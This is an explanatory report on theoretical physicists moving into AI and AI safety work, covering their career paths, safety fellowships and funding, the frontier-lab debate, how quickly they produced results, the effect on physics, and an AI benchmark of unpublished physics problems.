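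He then called a friend at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, who gave him a long reading list. During a week-long visit in 2023, he worked on a problem about random matrices but couldn't explain what it had to do with safety. He thought that only Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, really understood the plan.

Winer went on to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his office was next to string theorist Juan Maldacena's. He spent much of 2024 on machine learning theory with Boris Hanin, a mathematician at Princeton University. Winer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a paper with Hanin that describes deep networks in the language of physics. Winer now thinks his papers from this period were no use for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had been looking for projects that felt like safety research but would still produce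 academic papers.

In 2025 Winer returned to ARC for ten weeks. He estimated the chance of success at each step of its plan and multiplied the results to get 8.5 percent, a figure he warns is accurate only to an order of magnitude. He took this as a reason to give up until another visitor pointed out that an 8.5 percent chance of protecting everyone on Earth was worth a great deal.

ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights because ordinary testing is slow to become accurate and can miss rare failures. If a researcher runs a network on n random inputs and averages the results, the typical error is σ/√n, where σ is how much the outputs vary. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs probably won't appear in a million trials. Winer works on cases where these weight-based estimates can beat testing in small networks,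 according to MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)*.

ARC offered him a job at the end of the summer. He tried to divide his time between Berkeley and Princeton, but kept thinking about alignment while Maldacena discussed black holes at lunch. In December he told Maldacena he was leaving. He also asked for a clause in his contract stating that he was joining ARC as a physicist. The essay ends with an appeal to readers to apply to ARC, so it is partly an advertisement, but it also describes two years of confusion and wasted papers, which few recruiters admit to.

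### Fellowships, grants and self-study

MATS pairs each participant with an established researcher for two or three months of research, which often leads to a paper. Some then continue in an extension, as Hoogland did. The winter 2022–23 class had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. Hoogland told Hsu that almost everyone in that class was still in the field in some capacity, though he is more likely to have kept up with those who stayed. Riechers and Winer are now mentors themselves.

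Getting into AI safety has become much harder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that admission is nearly as competitive as at Harvard, which accepts roughly 4 percent of applicants. An applicant's chance of admission may therefore be about 5 percent, no better than a postdoc's chance of getting a tenure-track job in a typical year. But many applicants are probably students, and someone with a physics doctorate may do better than average.

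Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, is aimed more directly at scientists from other fields. Its three-month summer fellowship pairs about 20 people a year with safety mentors. It also runs a six-week residency in London that pays $6,000 to $15,000 and is open to PhD students and postdocs in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Established researchers can become affiliates for 6 to 12 months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, and the top rate is more than most postdocs earn.

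Its technical director, Lauren Greenspan, used to be a high-energy theorist. She then studied the relationship between science and society, and taught and advised undergraduates, before moving to AI safety. Her route was less direct than Jermyn's, and her profile doesn't give a reason for the move.

Greenspan's contributions include a research plan for applying renormalization to interpretability. Physicists use renormalization to replace a detailed description with a coarser one and work out which details still matter. She and her colleagues hope a similar method could help explain a neural network without following every weight. Their *Call for Collaboration* advertised paid projects lasting from a few months to a year, with weekly meetings and help with engineering. A theorist could therefore try safety research on a familiar subject without first becoming a good programmer.

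People often study on their own before applying to a fellowship. Jay, a newcomer who received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, spent five months in an online course learning and discussing the field's main ideas, then got a place at MATS. Others skip the fellowship and do independent research funded by grants. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older guide by a self-employed researcher, describes an income of about $90,000 from such grants. Each application took a day, and the reply came in about a month.

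*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) describes giving up after four years, mainly because of funding. The post isn't about physicists, but it shows that not everyone found funding as easily as Byrnes, who received a grant without requesting it. There is more money now, though Hoogland says that most of it has come from two funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both also support Principles of Intelligence. Physicists who leave academia to escape grant committees may therefore end up depending on even fewer funders.

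### Fear and curiosity

Like Hoogland and Byrnes, Roman read *Superintelligence* and did nothing at first. The book gave all three a reason to worry but didn't show them what a physicist could do about it. In *AI Safety Alignment*, Roman recalls reading it as a physics undergraduate in 2016 and thinking it important, but he assumed that a theoretical physicist couldn't work on it. In his first year of graduate school, he moved to an adviser who was himself switching from particle physics to machine learning.

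Yao left physics mainly to find a field with more opportunities for young people, and Misha Laskin had become impatient with slow results. Winer, however, still loved physics, and Riechers had a good job waiting. Concern about AI is a more convincing explanation for these two, because both gave up something they wanted.

Worry may have persuaded Winer, Hoogland and Riechers to work on AI safety, but the problems they chose also suited what they already knew and enjoyed. Winer was initially afraid of losing the work that made him feel useful, and only later focused on the danger to everyone else. Hoogland said he entered the field out of dread but followed his curiosity once there. Riechers wouldn't have moved if he hadn't found a use for his own theory.

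### Should safety researchers work at frontier labs?

AI companies now employ more safety researchers than anyone else, according to Hoogland. One of the field's longest-running disputes is whether those researchers make AI safer or mainly help the companies build it faster.

The best argument for joining an AI lab is that a safety method only matters if the people training the most powerful models use it. Someone inside can also study a new model before its release and test ideas at full scale. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, gave a similar reason for joining OpenAI's safety staff, saying that a machine learning lab was the best place for him to do the work (BetaKit, 2026). Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard physicist who joined Anthropic's oversight trust, said in a company statement that as a grandfather he wanted to help ensure AI benefits humanity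 (The Harvard Crimson).

The best argument against joining is that safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Hoogland's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it to make models do what people want. It also turned text predictors into helpful chatbots that companies could sell, and Hoogland says many safety researchers regret that. It is hard to know how much later chatbots would have arrived without these researchers' work, since companies had good reason to look for a similar method.

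Researchers who leave the labs still face this problem. Hsu pointed out to Hoogland that a better theory of learning would also help someone who cared only about making models more capable. Hoogland replied that he thinks understanding helps safety more than capabilities, but he had no measurement to support this. Timaeus acknowledged the risk at its founding. Byrnes avoids explaining in public what he thinks current models lack, in case he is right and someone uses it to build AGI sooner.

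Critics also doubt that safety staff can slow a company that is racing its rivals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He left two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but one employee may not see everything that a safety team prevents.

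Company shares also complicate the judgement of those who stay. At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he discussed whether people worried about AI should work at such companies. One reader replied that someone in his position should have as few financial conflicts of interest as possible. Another suggested instead that a warning might be more credible from someone who stood to lose money by giving it.

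The case for joining also depends on what a researcher wants to study. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher who left Google DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute says he had expected most of the safety research he cared about to fit better inside a company. He now calls that "a bad take". Some projects need the newest models or very large training runs, he writes, but there is far more to do outside than he had realised. This is especially true for theorists like Winer and Riechers, whose small networks and three-state processes don't require a frontier lab's computers.

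## How quickly did they become productive, and why?

The few theorists whose first results in AI have clear dates took five months to a year to produce them. That is fast for a change of field, but most of these theorists are well known because their early work was good, so they may not be typical. They also had experienced colleagues, and the field still had simple questions that nobody had answered carefully.

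### From arrival to first result

Samuel Schoenholz, who had worked on the theory of glasses, joined Google's residency when it opened in June 2016. By November, he and his colleagues had calculated how many layers a network can have before training fails (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016, *Deep Information Propagation*). Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish both began machine learning in 2018. That December, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explained how many examples a network can usefully learn from at once. Their best-known work, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), came 13 months later and measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows.

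*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019), by Dyer and Gur-Ari, two high-energy theorists at Google, used a tool from particle physics to study very wide neural networks. Yao Shunyu's first result was a product, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Physicist | Arrival | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenholz | June 2016 | Schoenholz and colleagues, November 2016 | About 5 months |
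| Kaplan | Early 2018, part-time | McCandlish and colleagues, December 2018 | 9 to 11 months |
| McCandlish | 2018, month unknown | The same paper | Less than a year |
| Kaplan | Early 2018, part-time | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | About 2 years |
| McCandlish | 2018, month unknown | The same paper | 1 to 2 years |
| Dyer and Gur-Ari | Unknown | Dyer and Gur-Ari, September 2019 | Unknown |
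| Yao | 1 October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Nearly 5 months |

The starting dates for Kaplan and McCandlish come from 钛媒体, which gives only the year for McCandlish. Kaplan was still a professor, so his nine to eleven months probably amounted to much less full-time work. The December paper lists him at both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI, although a career-profile website lists his OpenAI consulting job as starting the following month.

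Some of these physicists had a head start. In 2015, a year before he joined Google, Schoenholz published a paper with Ekin Dogus Cubuk and others that used machine learning to find weak spots in disordered solids. Dyer and Gur-Ari's 2019 paper followed one they wrote with Dan Roberts in December 2018 on how networks train.

### Schoenholz's first five months

In June 2016, the month Schoenholz arrived, Ben Poole and colleagues posted a paper about untrained neural networks. Two of those colleagues, Surya Ganguli and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, became Schoenholz's co-authors. Poole's group used mean-field theory, in which physicists replace the many separate influences on one particle with a simple statistical summary. By applying it to the units of a network, they had already found that untrained networks have two phases.

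A network's weights start as random numbers, and the phase depends on the typical size the researcher chooses for them. If the weights are small, two different pictures look more alike after every layer they pass through, until the network can't tell them apart. Physicists call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, when the weights are large, even two nearly identical pictures end up looking unrelated.

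It is unclear what Schoenholz did in each month from July to October, but the argument has a natural order. He and his colleagues began by calculating how quickly the difference between two pictures disappears. In the ordered phase, each layer eventually multiplies it by a constant χ, which is less than 1. After l layers the fraction left is about

χˡ = e^(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ.

ξ is a depth, measured in layers. If χ is 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and after 50 layers only half a percent of the difference remains. If χ is 0.99, ξ is about 100 layers, and 61 percent remains after 50. At the boundary between the phases, χ equals 1 and ξ is infinite. Condensed-matter theorists know this behaviour well, because a similar length becomes infinite when a magnet reaches the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

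The group then found that the same χ controls the error signal that travels backwards through a network during training. The signal fades in the ordered phase and grows out of control in the chaotic phase, two problems engineers had known about since the early 1990s. The group also showed that dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, removes the sharp boundary between the phases and so limits how deep a network can be.

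This led to a prediction that a computer could test: a network will train only if its depth isn't much larger than ξ. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on two standard sets of small images and found that the prediction held. They posted the paper in early November, around the submission deadline for the ICLR conference.

Schoenholz contributed substantive physics and tested it. But he started with a partly developed theory, expressed in terms he already knew, and worked with two of the people who had developed it. The networks were simple and small enough to train many times. A newcomer with a harder question and no such colleagues would probably have needed longer.

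### Kaplan and McCandlish

Kaplan and McCandlish's first paper was about the batch, the group of examples a network learns from at each training step. Different chips can process different examples at the same time, so a larger batch can shorten training. Past a certain size, though, extra examples add little to what the network learns from the others. Researchers had mostly found good sizes by trial and error, and for several years they trained networks on two standard tasks with much smaller batches than they could have used.

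McCandlish and colleagues found a simple way to predict the useful limit. Each example suggests a direction in which to change the weights, and the examples disagree. The gradient noise scale 𝓑 measures how large the disagreement is compared with the average direction. With a batch of B examples, the best possible progress in one step is

progress = maximum progress / (1 + 𝓑/B).

If 𝓑 is 1,000, each step makes 9 percent of the maximum progress with a batch of 100, 50 percent with a batch of 1,000 and 91 percent with a batch of 10,000. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 therefore makes each step more than five times as useful, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 makes each step less than twice as useful.

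They tested the idea on eight tasks, including recognising images and playing video games, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. McCandlish did the work as an OpenAI Fellow. He and Kaplan supplied a short theory and a lot of testing. The hardest case was an agent that played Dota 2, a complicated team game, and fourteen members of the OpenAI team that had built it took those measurements.

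For the scaling laws paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and plotted the loss against the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power. When neither of the other two was holding the model back, each plot followed a power law. For the number of weights N, it was

L = (c/N)^0.076,

where c is a constant. Doubling N lowered the loss by about 5 percent, and multiplying it by ten lowered it by about 16 percent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A company could now estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it.

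"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" credits Kaplan and McCandlish with leading the research. Four colleagues had built the fast transformer code, three had assembled the text, and Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout. The physicists asked the question and ran the investigation, but they couldn't have answered it in two years if they had first had to build the code and assemble the text themselves.

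### A tool from particle physics

Dyer and Gur-Ari made the most direct use of their old field. Particle theorists use drawings called Feynman diagrams to keep track of the terms in a long calculation. Dyer and Gur-Ari adapted the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's version of these diagrams to neural networks with many units in each layer.

They used it to work out how quickly various averages shrink as n grows. An average involves m functions multiplied together, and the derivatives they share link some of them into groups. If e groups have an even number of members and o groups have an odd number, the average grows no faster than n raised to the power

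s = e + o/2 − m/2.

One important case is how learning from one example changes a network's answer to another. In a very wide network, this effect stays almost fixed during training, which makes training much easier to calculate. Here m is 4, with no even groups and two odd ones, so s is −1 and the change in the effect during training shrinks like 1/n. Making the network 100 times wider should then make that change 100 times smaller. Earlier researchers had only shown that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, which guarantees only a factor of ten.

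The rule was a conjecture, which the two theorists proved for simplified networks and some special cases. They tested other cases on networks between 128 and 8,192 units wide. The limit held in every test, and in two kinds of network one average shrank faster than the rule required, roughly as 1/n² rather than 1/n. They also calculated how a network of finite width differs from an infinitely wide one.

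They had presented an earlier version at the 2019 workshop Theoretical Physics for Deep Learning. By then physicists could publish machine learning papers that used the methods of physics, and find readers who understood those methods. This made it easier for newcomers to produce a first paper, but the paper wasn't necessarily useful to engineers.

### What the Claude release date measures

Yao's interval of nearly five months measures something different. He says he arrived as Anthropic was beginning research for what became Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that he found it exciting to see his work immediately affect the company's best model. He worked on reinforcement learning, but a large team built the model, and outsiders can't isolate his contribution.

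The case shows that a theorist whose first AI job was at Anthropic could join research on a new model straight away. It doesn't show how quickly the theorist learned, because the company decided when to release the model. A slower learner who joined the same team on the same day would have had the same interval before the release.

Frontier labs no longer publish their core research, which hides failures as well as successes. A theorist who joined Google in 2016 and produced nothing would have had a visible gap in their publication record. Such a gap today might mean that the work was bad or that it was too valuable to reveal. Researchers who move to industry also publish much less in general, so counting papers would now make many productive physicists look idle.

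### Amodei's claim about physicists

Dario Amodei made the best-known claim about how fast physicists learn. He told Patel in 2023 that when Anthropic hires somebody with a physics PhD, they can "learn ML and contribute just very quickly in most cases." As the head of a company that had hired dozens of physicists, he had seen far more cases than the table above includes. But he had also chosen those physicists, and it would have reflected badly on him if they had been slow. He didn't define "contribute" or "quickly", and he hasn't published the internal statistics he has mentioned.

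He said that they got up to speed quickly because machine learning didn't yet have "an enormous amount of depth", which partly weakens the case that physicists are special. If so, other clever people with strong mathematics should have managed it too. Justin Gilmer, whose PhD was in mathematics, was in the same residency as Schoenholz and was the second author of *Deep Information Propagation*, which took five months.

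Amodei's start also had a lot to do with the job he was given. He isn't a theorist by training, and he knew little about machine learning when he joined Baidu in 2014. His group's task was simply to build the best speech recogniser it could, with plenty of data and chips. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and the results improved each time. He called this "almost like beginner's luck". He pointed out that a postdoc has to come up with an idea that seems clever and new, which discourages such simple experiments.

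The speech system, Deep Speech 2, came out in December 2015, 13 months after he started. He didn't realise at first that his observation about scale was unusual, and he only became confident in 2017 that it applied beyond speech. A beginner could take up the question because few experts had thought it worth asking.

### The pivot penalty

The best evidence that changing fields is hard comes from *The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein, Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones, Nature, 2025). It uses millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers move from their earlier work and how much impact the new work has. The pivot penalty is the drop in impact as the move gets larger.

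For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same researcher had cited before. If **a** and **b** list how often each journal appears in the old and new references, the size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The pivot ranges from 0, for a paper that cites the journals its author cited before in the same proportions, to 1, for a paper that cites none of them. If a theorist who has always cited a single physics journal writes a paper with half its references to that journal and half to a machine learning journal, the pivot is about 0.29.

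Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. The pattern appeared in almost every field and at every career stage, and it had grown stronger over five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, when the subject was urgent and attracted enormous attention.

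The result is hard to apply to theorists in AI. The study measures how often others cite a paper, not how long its author took to learn the subject. It doesn't count improvements to a model that a company sells. It also averages over many fields, most of them older and slower than machine learning, and machine learning researchers publish more in conferences than in journals.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data. But the reviewer thought the study had explored the benefits of pivoting too little, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the penalty. The reviewer also questioned using journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers had pivoted.

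Still, the penalty is compatible with the successes in the table. If between 200 and 1,100 theorists have moved since 2015 and each wrote one paper in the new field, a success rate of 2.2 percent would produce between 4 and 24 high-impact papers. The average rate of 5 percent, with no penalty, would produce between 10 and 55. A handful of famous papers fits either rate. We would need to know how the other movers' papers did to tell which rate is closer.

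### When old expertise becomes a burden

Some evidence from machine learning suggests the opposite. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, before deep learning became dominant. They measured how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their old ones, then compared this with the researcher's number of papers and citations.

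Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made no clear difference to citations, but afterwards it was a disadvantage. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity to earlier work went with a drop of about 2.7 points on a 100-point citation ranking. The disadvantage was close to zero in the first three years and grew over the decade. However, people who stuck to their old subjects published more papers, and the most prolific researchers were the least likely to change.

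This gives some support to Amodei's remark, in Amodei and Midha, that prior knowledge can be a disadvantage in a fast-changing field. If established researchers were slow to change, they may also have left questions open for newcomers. But when Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent ones ranked only about one place lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

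Everyone in the sample was already a machine learning researcher, so they could drop an old method and keep their programming skills, their contacts and much of what they had read. A string theorist has to acquire all of these. The study therefore suggests that old knowledge of machine learning became less useful after 2012, but it doesn't show that knowledge of physics became more useful.

Bao and colleagues also checked for survivorship bias, which nobody has done for the physicists. In their sample, 1,398 people published in 2012 and 588 in 2015. Those who dropped out tended to be junior and to have published little, but they weren't noticeably more or less attached to their old subjects. Including them, on the assumption that their citations would have stayed at the earlier level, made the disadvantage slightly larger.

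### The missing comparison group

The table includes only people who produced notable work. Google's first residency class had 27 members, and Schoenholz is in the table because his paper became well known. A physicist in the same class who spent a year on a failed project would be much harder to find. So would people who did poorly at Anthropic, since they have little reason to give interviews.

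Even a full list of physicists wouldn't show that they learned unusually fast without a comparison group, and the obvious one is new computer science PhDs in the same jobs. Producing a paper in five months would be respectable for a physicist who also had to learn the field if computer scientists in the residency typically took three months to produce a comparable one, and remarkable if they took a year. Nobody seems to have published the typical time for either group.

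The residency would be a good place to compare how quickly physicists and others became productive, because it took people from several fields and gave them all the same 12 months. Someone could find when each member of the early classes wrote a first paper, and count those who never did. The comparison would still cover only a few physicists, who weren't typical because they had been chosen over many other applicants. A frontier lab could do better by recording when each new employee's work first improved a model, including employees who later left.

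Most of the papers in the table had authors who already knew machine learning, which makes it even harder to isolate the physicists' own ability. Limited evidence from PhD admissions suggests that such contacts help people change fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that an average change of subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. The penalty looked about three-quarters smaller for applicants who had a recommender in the new field, but that difference could be chance. Admission is also only weak evidence of how well someone will do research.

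Dyer and Gur-Ari are the exception, since their 2019 paper had no co-author from computer science. They also chose a question on which particle theorists already had an advantage.

### The habits that carried over

Physicists didn't have to learn all of machine learning from the beginning. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (Mehta, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a guide based on a graduate course at Boston University, assumes that the reader knows linear algebra, probability and statistical mechanics. Physicists will also recognize several standard methods, including Monte Carlo, which estimates an answer by drawing random samples. Physicists invented some of these methods for their own problems.

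Kaplan thought the most useful habit was more general. He told an interviewer that physics had trained him to look for the biggest and most important trends and describe them as precisely as possible, 钛媒体 reports. In the scaling laws paper, for example, networks with different numbers of layers followed different curves when Kaplan and colleagues counted every weight in a model. Once they left out the weights that only convert words into numbers and back, almost all the networks fell on one line. Physicists learn to try such changes because messy measurements often form a simple pattern when plotted against the right quantity.

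Looking for simple trends works better for some questions than others. Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, which he had rarely seen outside physics. But he said they couldn't predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming, and compared the problem to weather, where the average is much easier to predict than a particular day. A theorist who is good at finding averages may not be much help in predicting when a model will become dangerous.

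Physicists also brought their habit of making assumptions they know are false and checking how much error this introduces. To derive the noise scale, McCandlish and colleagues made what they called "many unfounded assumptions". They then simplified the formula further by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, which they knew was false. The simpler version usually differed from the full one by only a small constant factor, and it took much less computation.

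The physicists usually checked their ideas on a computer. Dyer and Gur-Ari used numerical tests where they had no proof, and Schoenholz trained networks to see whether his theory was right. This suited machine learning, where researchers put experimental results and intuition ahead of formal proof, according to Mehta and colleagues. It also suited Yao, who had left physics partly because it lacked experiments.

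Specialist physics knowledge mattered less often. Feynman diagrams and mean-field theory were useful for understanding networks, but Kaplan didn't need string theory to plot a model's loss, and Yao's research on black holes had no obvious connection to work on Claude. Physicists mostly carried over the habit of guessing a simple rule and testing it, which an experimentalist or an economist might also have.

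### What they had to learn

Software engineering was the most obvious gap in their skills. Many theorists can program, but they usually write short programs for themselves. A large model needs code that many people can change and thousands of chips can run. Most physicists fail Google's programming interview, according to the physicist who gave the careers talk at Berkeley Lab. Kaplan and McCandlish could rely on colleagues' code, so their speed isn't a good guide for somebody who joins a small start-up and has to write their own.

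Mehta and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with practical exercises in Python. They warned that machine learning textbooks are long and use unfamiliar language. Their guide is over 100 pages long but leaves out reinforcement learning, the subject Yao worked on at Anthropic. Anyone who finished it in 2019 and later took a job like his would still have had to learn reinforcement learning, itself a large subject.

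Newcomers also had to learn the literature, because they could easily spend months on something others had already done. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other researchers had already used measures similar to the noise scale. Dyer and Gur-Ari found that a paper published while they were finishing theirs contained many of the same equations. The work still had some value in both cases.

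Newcomers can catch up by reading if the field is small enough. When Amodei took up cancer research as a postdoc, he spent weekends reading every published paper on a topic, as his supervisor, Parag Mallick, later recalled, according to 钛媒体. That would have been possible for a narrow topic in deep learning in 2014, but not for language models today.

Experimental controls were harder, even for people with experienced colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues advised companies to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and not quite twice the data. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla took about the same computing power to train as an earlier DeepMind model four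 times its size, but beat it because Chinchilla had learned from over four times as much text.

Hoffmann's group suspected the learning rate schedule, which sets how large the updates to the weights are at each stage of training. Kaplan's group had used the same length of schedule for nearly every run, whether or not it suited the run. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found different causes. Kaplan's group had left out the computation in a network's last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not adjusted other training settings to each model's size.

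The power laws survived, and by 2023 Amodei was describing the newer rule as the basic logic of scaling. The mistake wasn't simply a physicist's, because eight other people had signed the paper, several of them very experienced. But it shows the risk of fitting a straight line to data, a favourite method of physicists. A line that holds across seven powers of ten looks so convincing that it's easy to stop asking what else changed over that range.

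### Slower starts

Other theorists took much longer. Counting from AlphaGo's win in 2016, Misha Laskin took two or three years just to get a research job. Unlike Kaplan, he had no friend at a lab, and he had a company to run.

Jiang Xu's move into AI also began with AlphaGo. He taught himself Python, took Andrew Ng's online course and worked on open-source projects before getting his first AI job in Silicon Valley, according to 钛媒体. He joined OpenAI a year later. He says the first job came easily, but counting only from the day he was hired would leave out the unpaid study he did beforehand.

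Despite having excellent colleagues, Michael Winer wrote papers on machine learning theory that he now thinks were no use for the safety problem he wanted to work on. A table like the one above would still list him as quickly productive because of those papers.

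## What has the migration done to theoretical physics?

Theoretical physics has lost some talented people to AI, though nobody has measured how much research it lost with them. It has also gained AI models that can do most of the calculations theorists used to give their students. That helps established physicists, but it makes the field less attractive to people who hoped to build a career on calculating.

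### What physicists say about the loss

Adam Falkowski told Wolchover that he wasn't sure particle physics still got "the best of the best". He thought the rewards had become too distant, and that somebody who wants to change the world now will go into AI. But he was talking mostly about experimental physics, so his remark is weak evidence about theorists. Wolchover concluded that the brain drain appeared to be real, but her main example was Jared Kaplan.

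If Cari Cesarotti is right that talk of decline is self-fulfilling, the field is losing students who never apply as well as the people who leave. Applications to high-energy theory should then have fallen by more than applications to condensed-matter theory, which few people have called dead. Nobody seems to have published the numbers of applications or new PhDs by subfield needed to check this, and the hiring counts are too incomplete to settle it.

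Broader reports suggest other reasons for leaving. Times Higher Education's *UK physics postdocs ‘planning for alternative employment’* (2026) describes a survey in which only 11 percent of early-career physicists were preparing for a research career in Britain, after a series of funding cuts. Feder's *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (2026) reports that worries about funding and visas are making young scientists in the United States doubt whether to pursue research. Feder's *Smaller share of physics grads enter workforce* (2026) reports a fall in the share of physics graduates taking jobs, so there is no obvious rush into industry among graduates in general. Even if somebody found a fall in applications to study theory, AI companies might not be the cause.

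### Evidence from computer science

The best measurement of what a field loses to AI companies comes from computer science. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched researchers who published at 89 conferences with their online career profiles, and followed about 150,000 of them. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61 to 47 percent. The share working at six big companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent.

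Miserocchi and colleagues studied how a publication affects a career using the ICLR conference, which makes its reviews public even for papers it rejects. They took about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar careers and reviewer scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, so the companies seem to spot promising people before they have permanent university jobs.

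Five years after the move, researchers at the six companies were publishing about 57 percent less, relative to people who had taken tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46 percent and their papers in other areas by 65 percent. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that public research loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers each year. The estimate is too high if people published more than usual to attract a job offer, and too low if their output would have kept growing. The people who moved produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers than before, but fewer in other areas.

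A theorist who moves into AI may stop writing physics papers, so the loss to physics could be greater than 65 percent per person. But the study compares people who moved with people who got tenure-track jobs, and most theorists wouldn't have got one.

If each of the 200 to 1,100 theorists who have moved would otherwise have written two physics papers a year, which is a guess, physics is missing roughly 400 to 2,200 papers a year. If only 10 to 20 percent of those theorists would have found permanent posts, the lasting loss is 40 to 440 papers a year. Even that may be too high, because co-authors would have written some of those papers anyway.

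### Would physics have kept them?

Suppose 100 postdocs compete for 12 jobs and the ten strongest candidates leave for AI. Departments still hire 12 people, and ten of the jobs go to candidates who would otherwise have been rejected. Physics loses the work that those who left would have done as postdocs, plus whatever they would have achieved beyond what their replacements achieve. That difference may be small if hiring committees were choosing among nearly equal candidates, but it could be large if a few people make most of the important discoveries.

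This argument doesn't cover people who already had faculty jobs, such as Kaplan and Maissam Barkeshli. If a university doesn't replace a professor who resigns, the field loses the job as well as the person.

### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. It got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and his colleagues then collected 50 such problems from specialists for a proper test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes that test.

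Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some came from physicists' private notes, but more often the contributor changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their own papers. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known methods are enough to solve them. A leading specialist would typically need up to a day to solve one.

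One problem is to calculate the Page time of a particular black hole, which is roughly when information about what fell in starts to come back out. A published paper gives the method for five-dimensional spacetime, and the solver has to redo it for four dimensions. The four-dimensional equations have no exact solution and break down at the end points, so the solver also has to write a careful computer program. Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, took about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

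The models worked without hints and could write and run programs. They tried the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
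| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra initially scored nearly 90 percent. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The specialists checked and agreed. The one problem it missed required finding an equation for a given curve, and the intended answer depended partly on a play on words.

The scores without web search were almost as high, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. A human could not have solved some of the problems without looking up the paper that defined the notation.

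Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, Astra's true success rate with web search could be between about 89 and nearly 100 percent. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so answers may have leaked. One of the project's two coordinators works for Google DeepMind, but this probably didn't bias the result, since Google's model came third.

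Faulty answer keys have also lowered models' scores on older tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that experts corrected or removed bad questions from six sets of physics problems. On one set, CMT-Benchmark, an earlier OpenAI model's score rose from 61 to 87 percent.

### How theorists use the models

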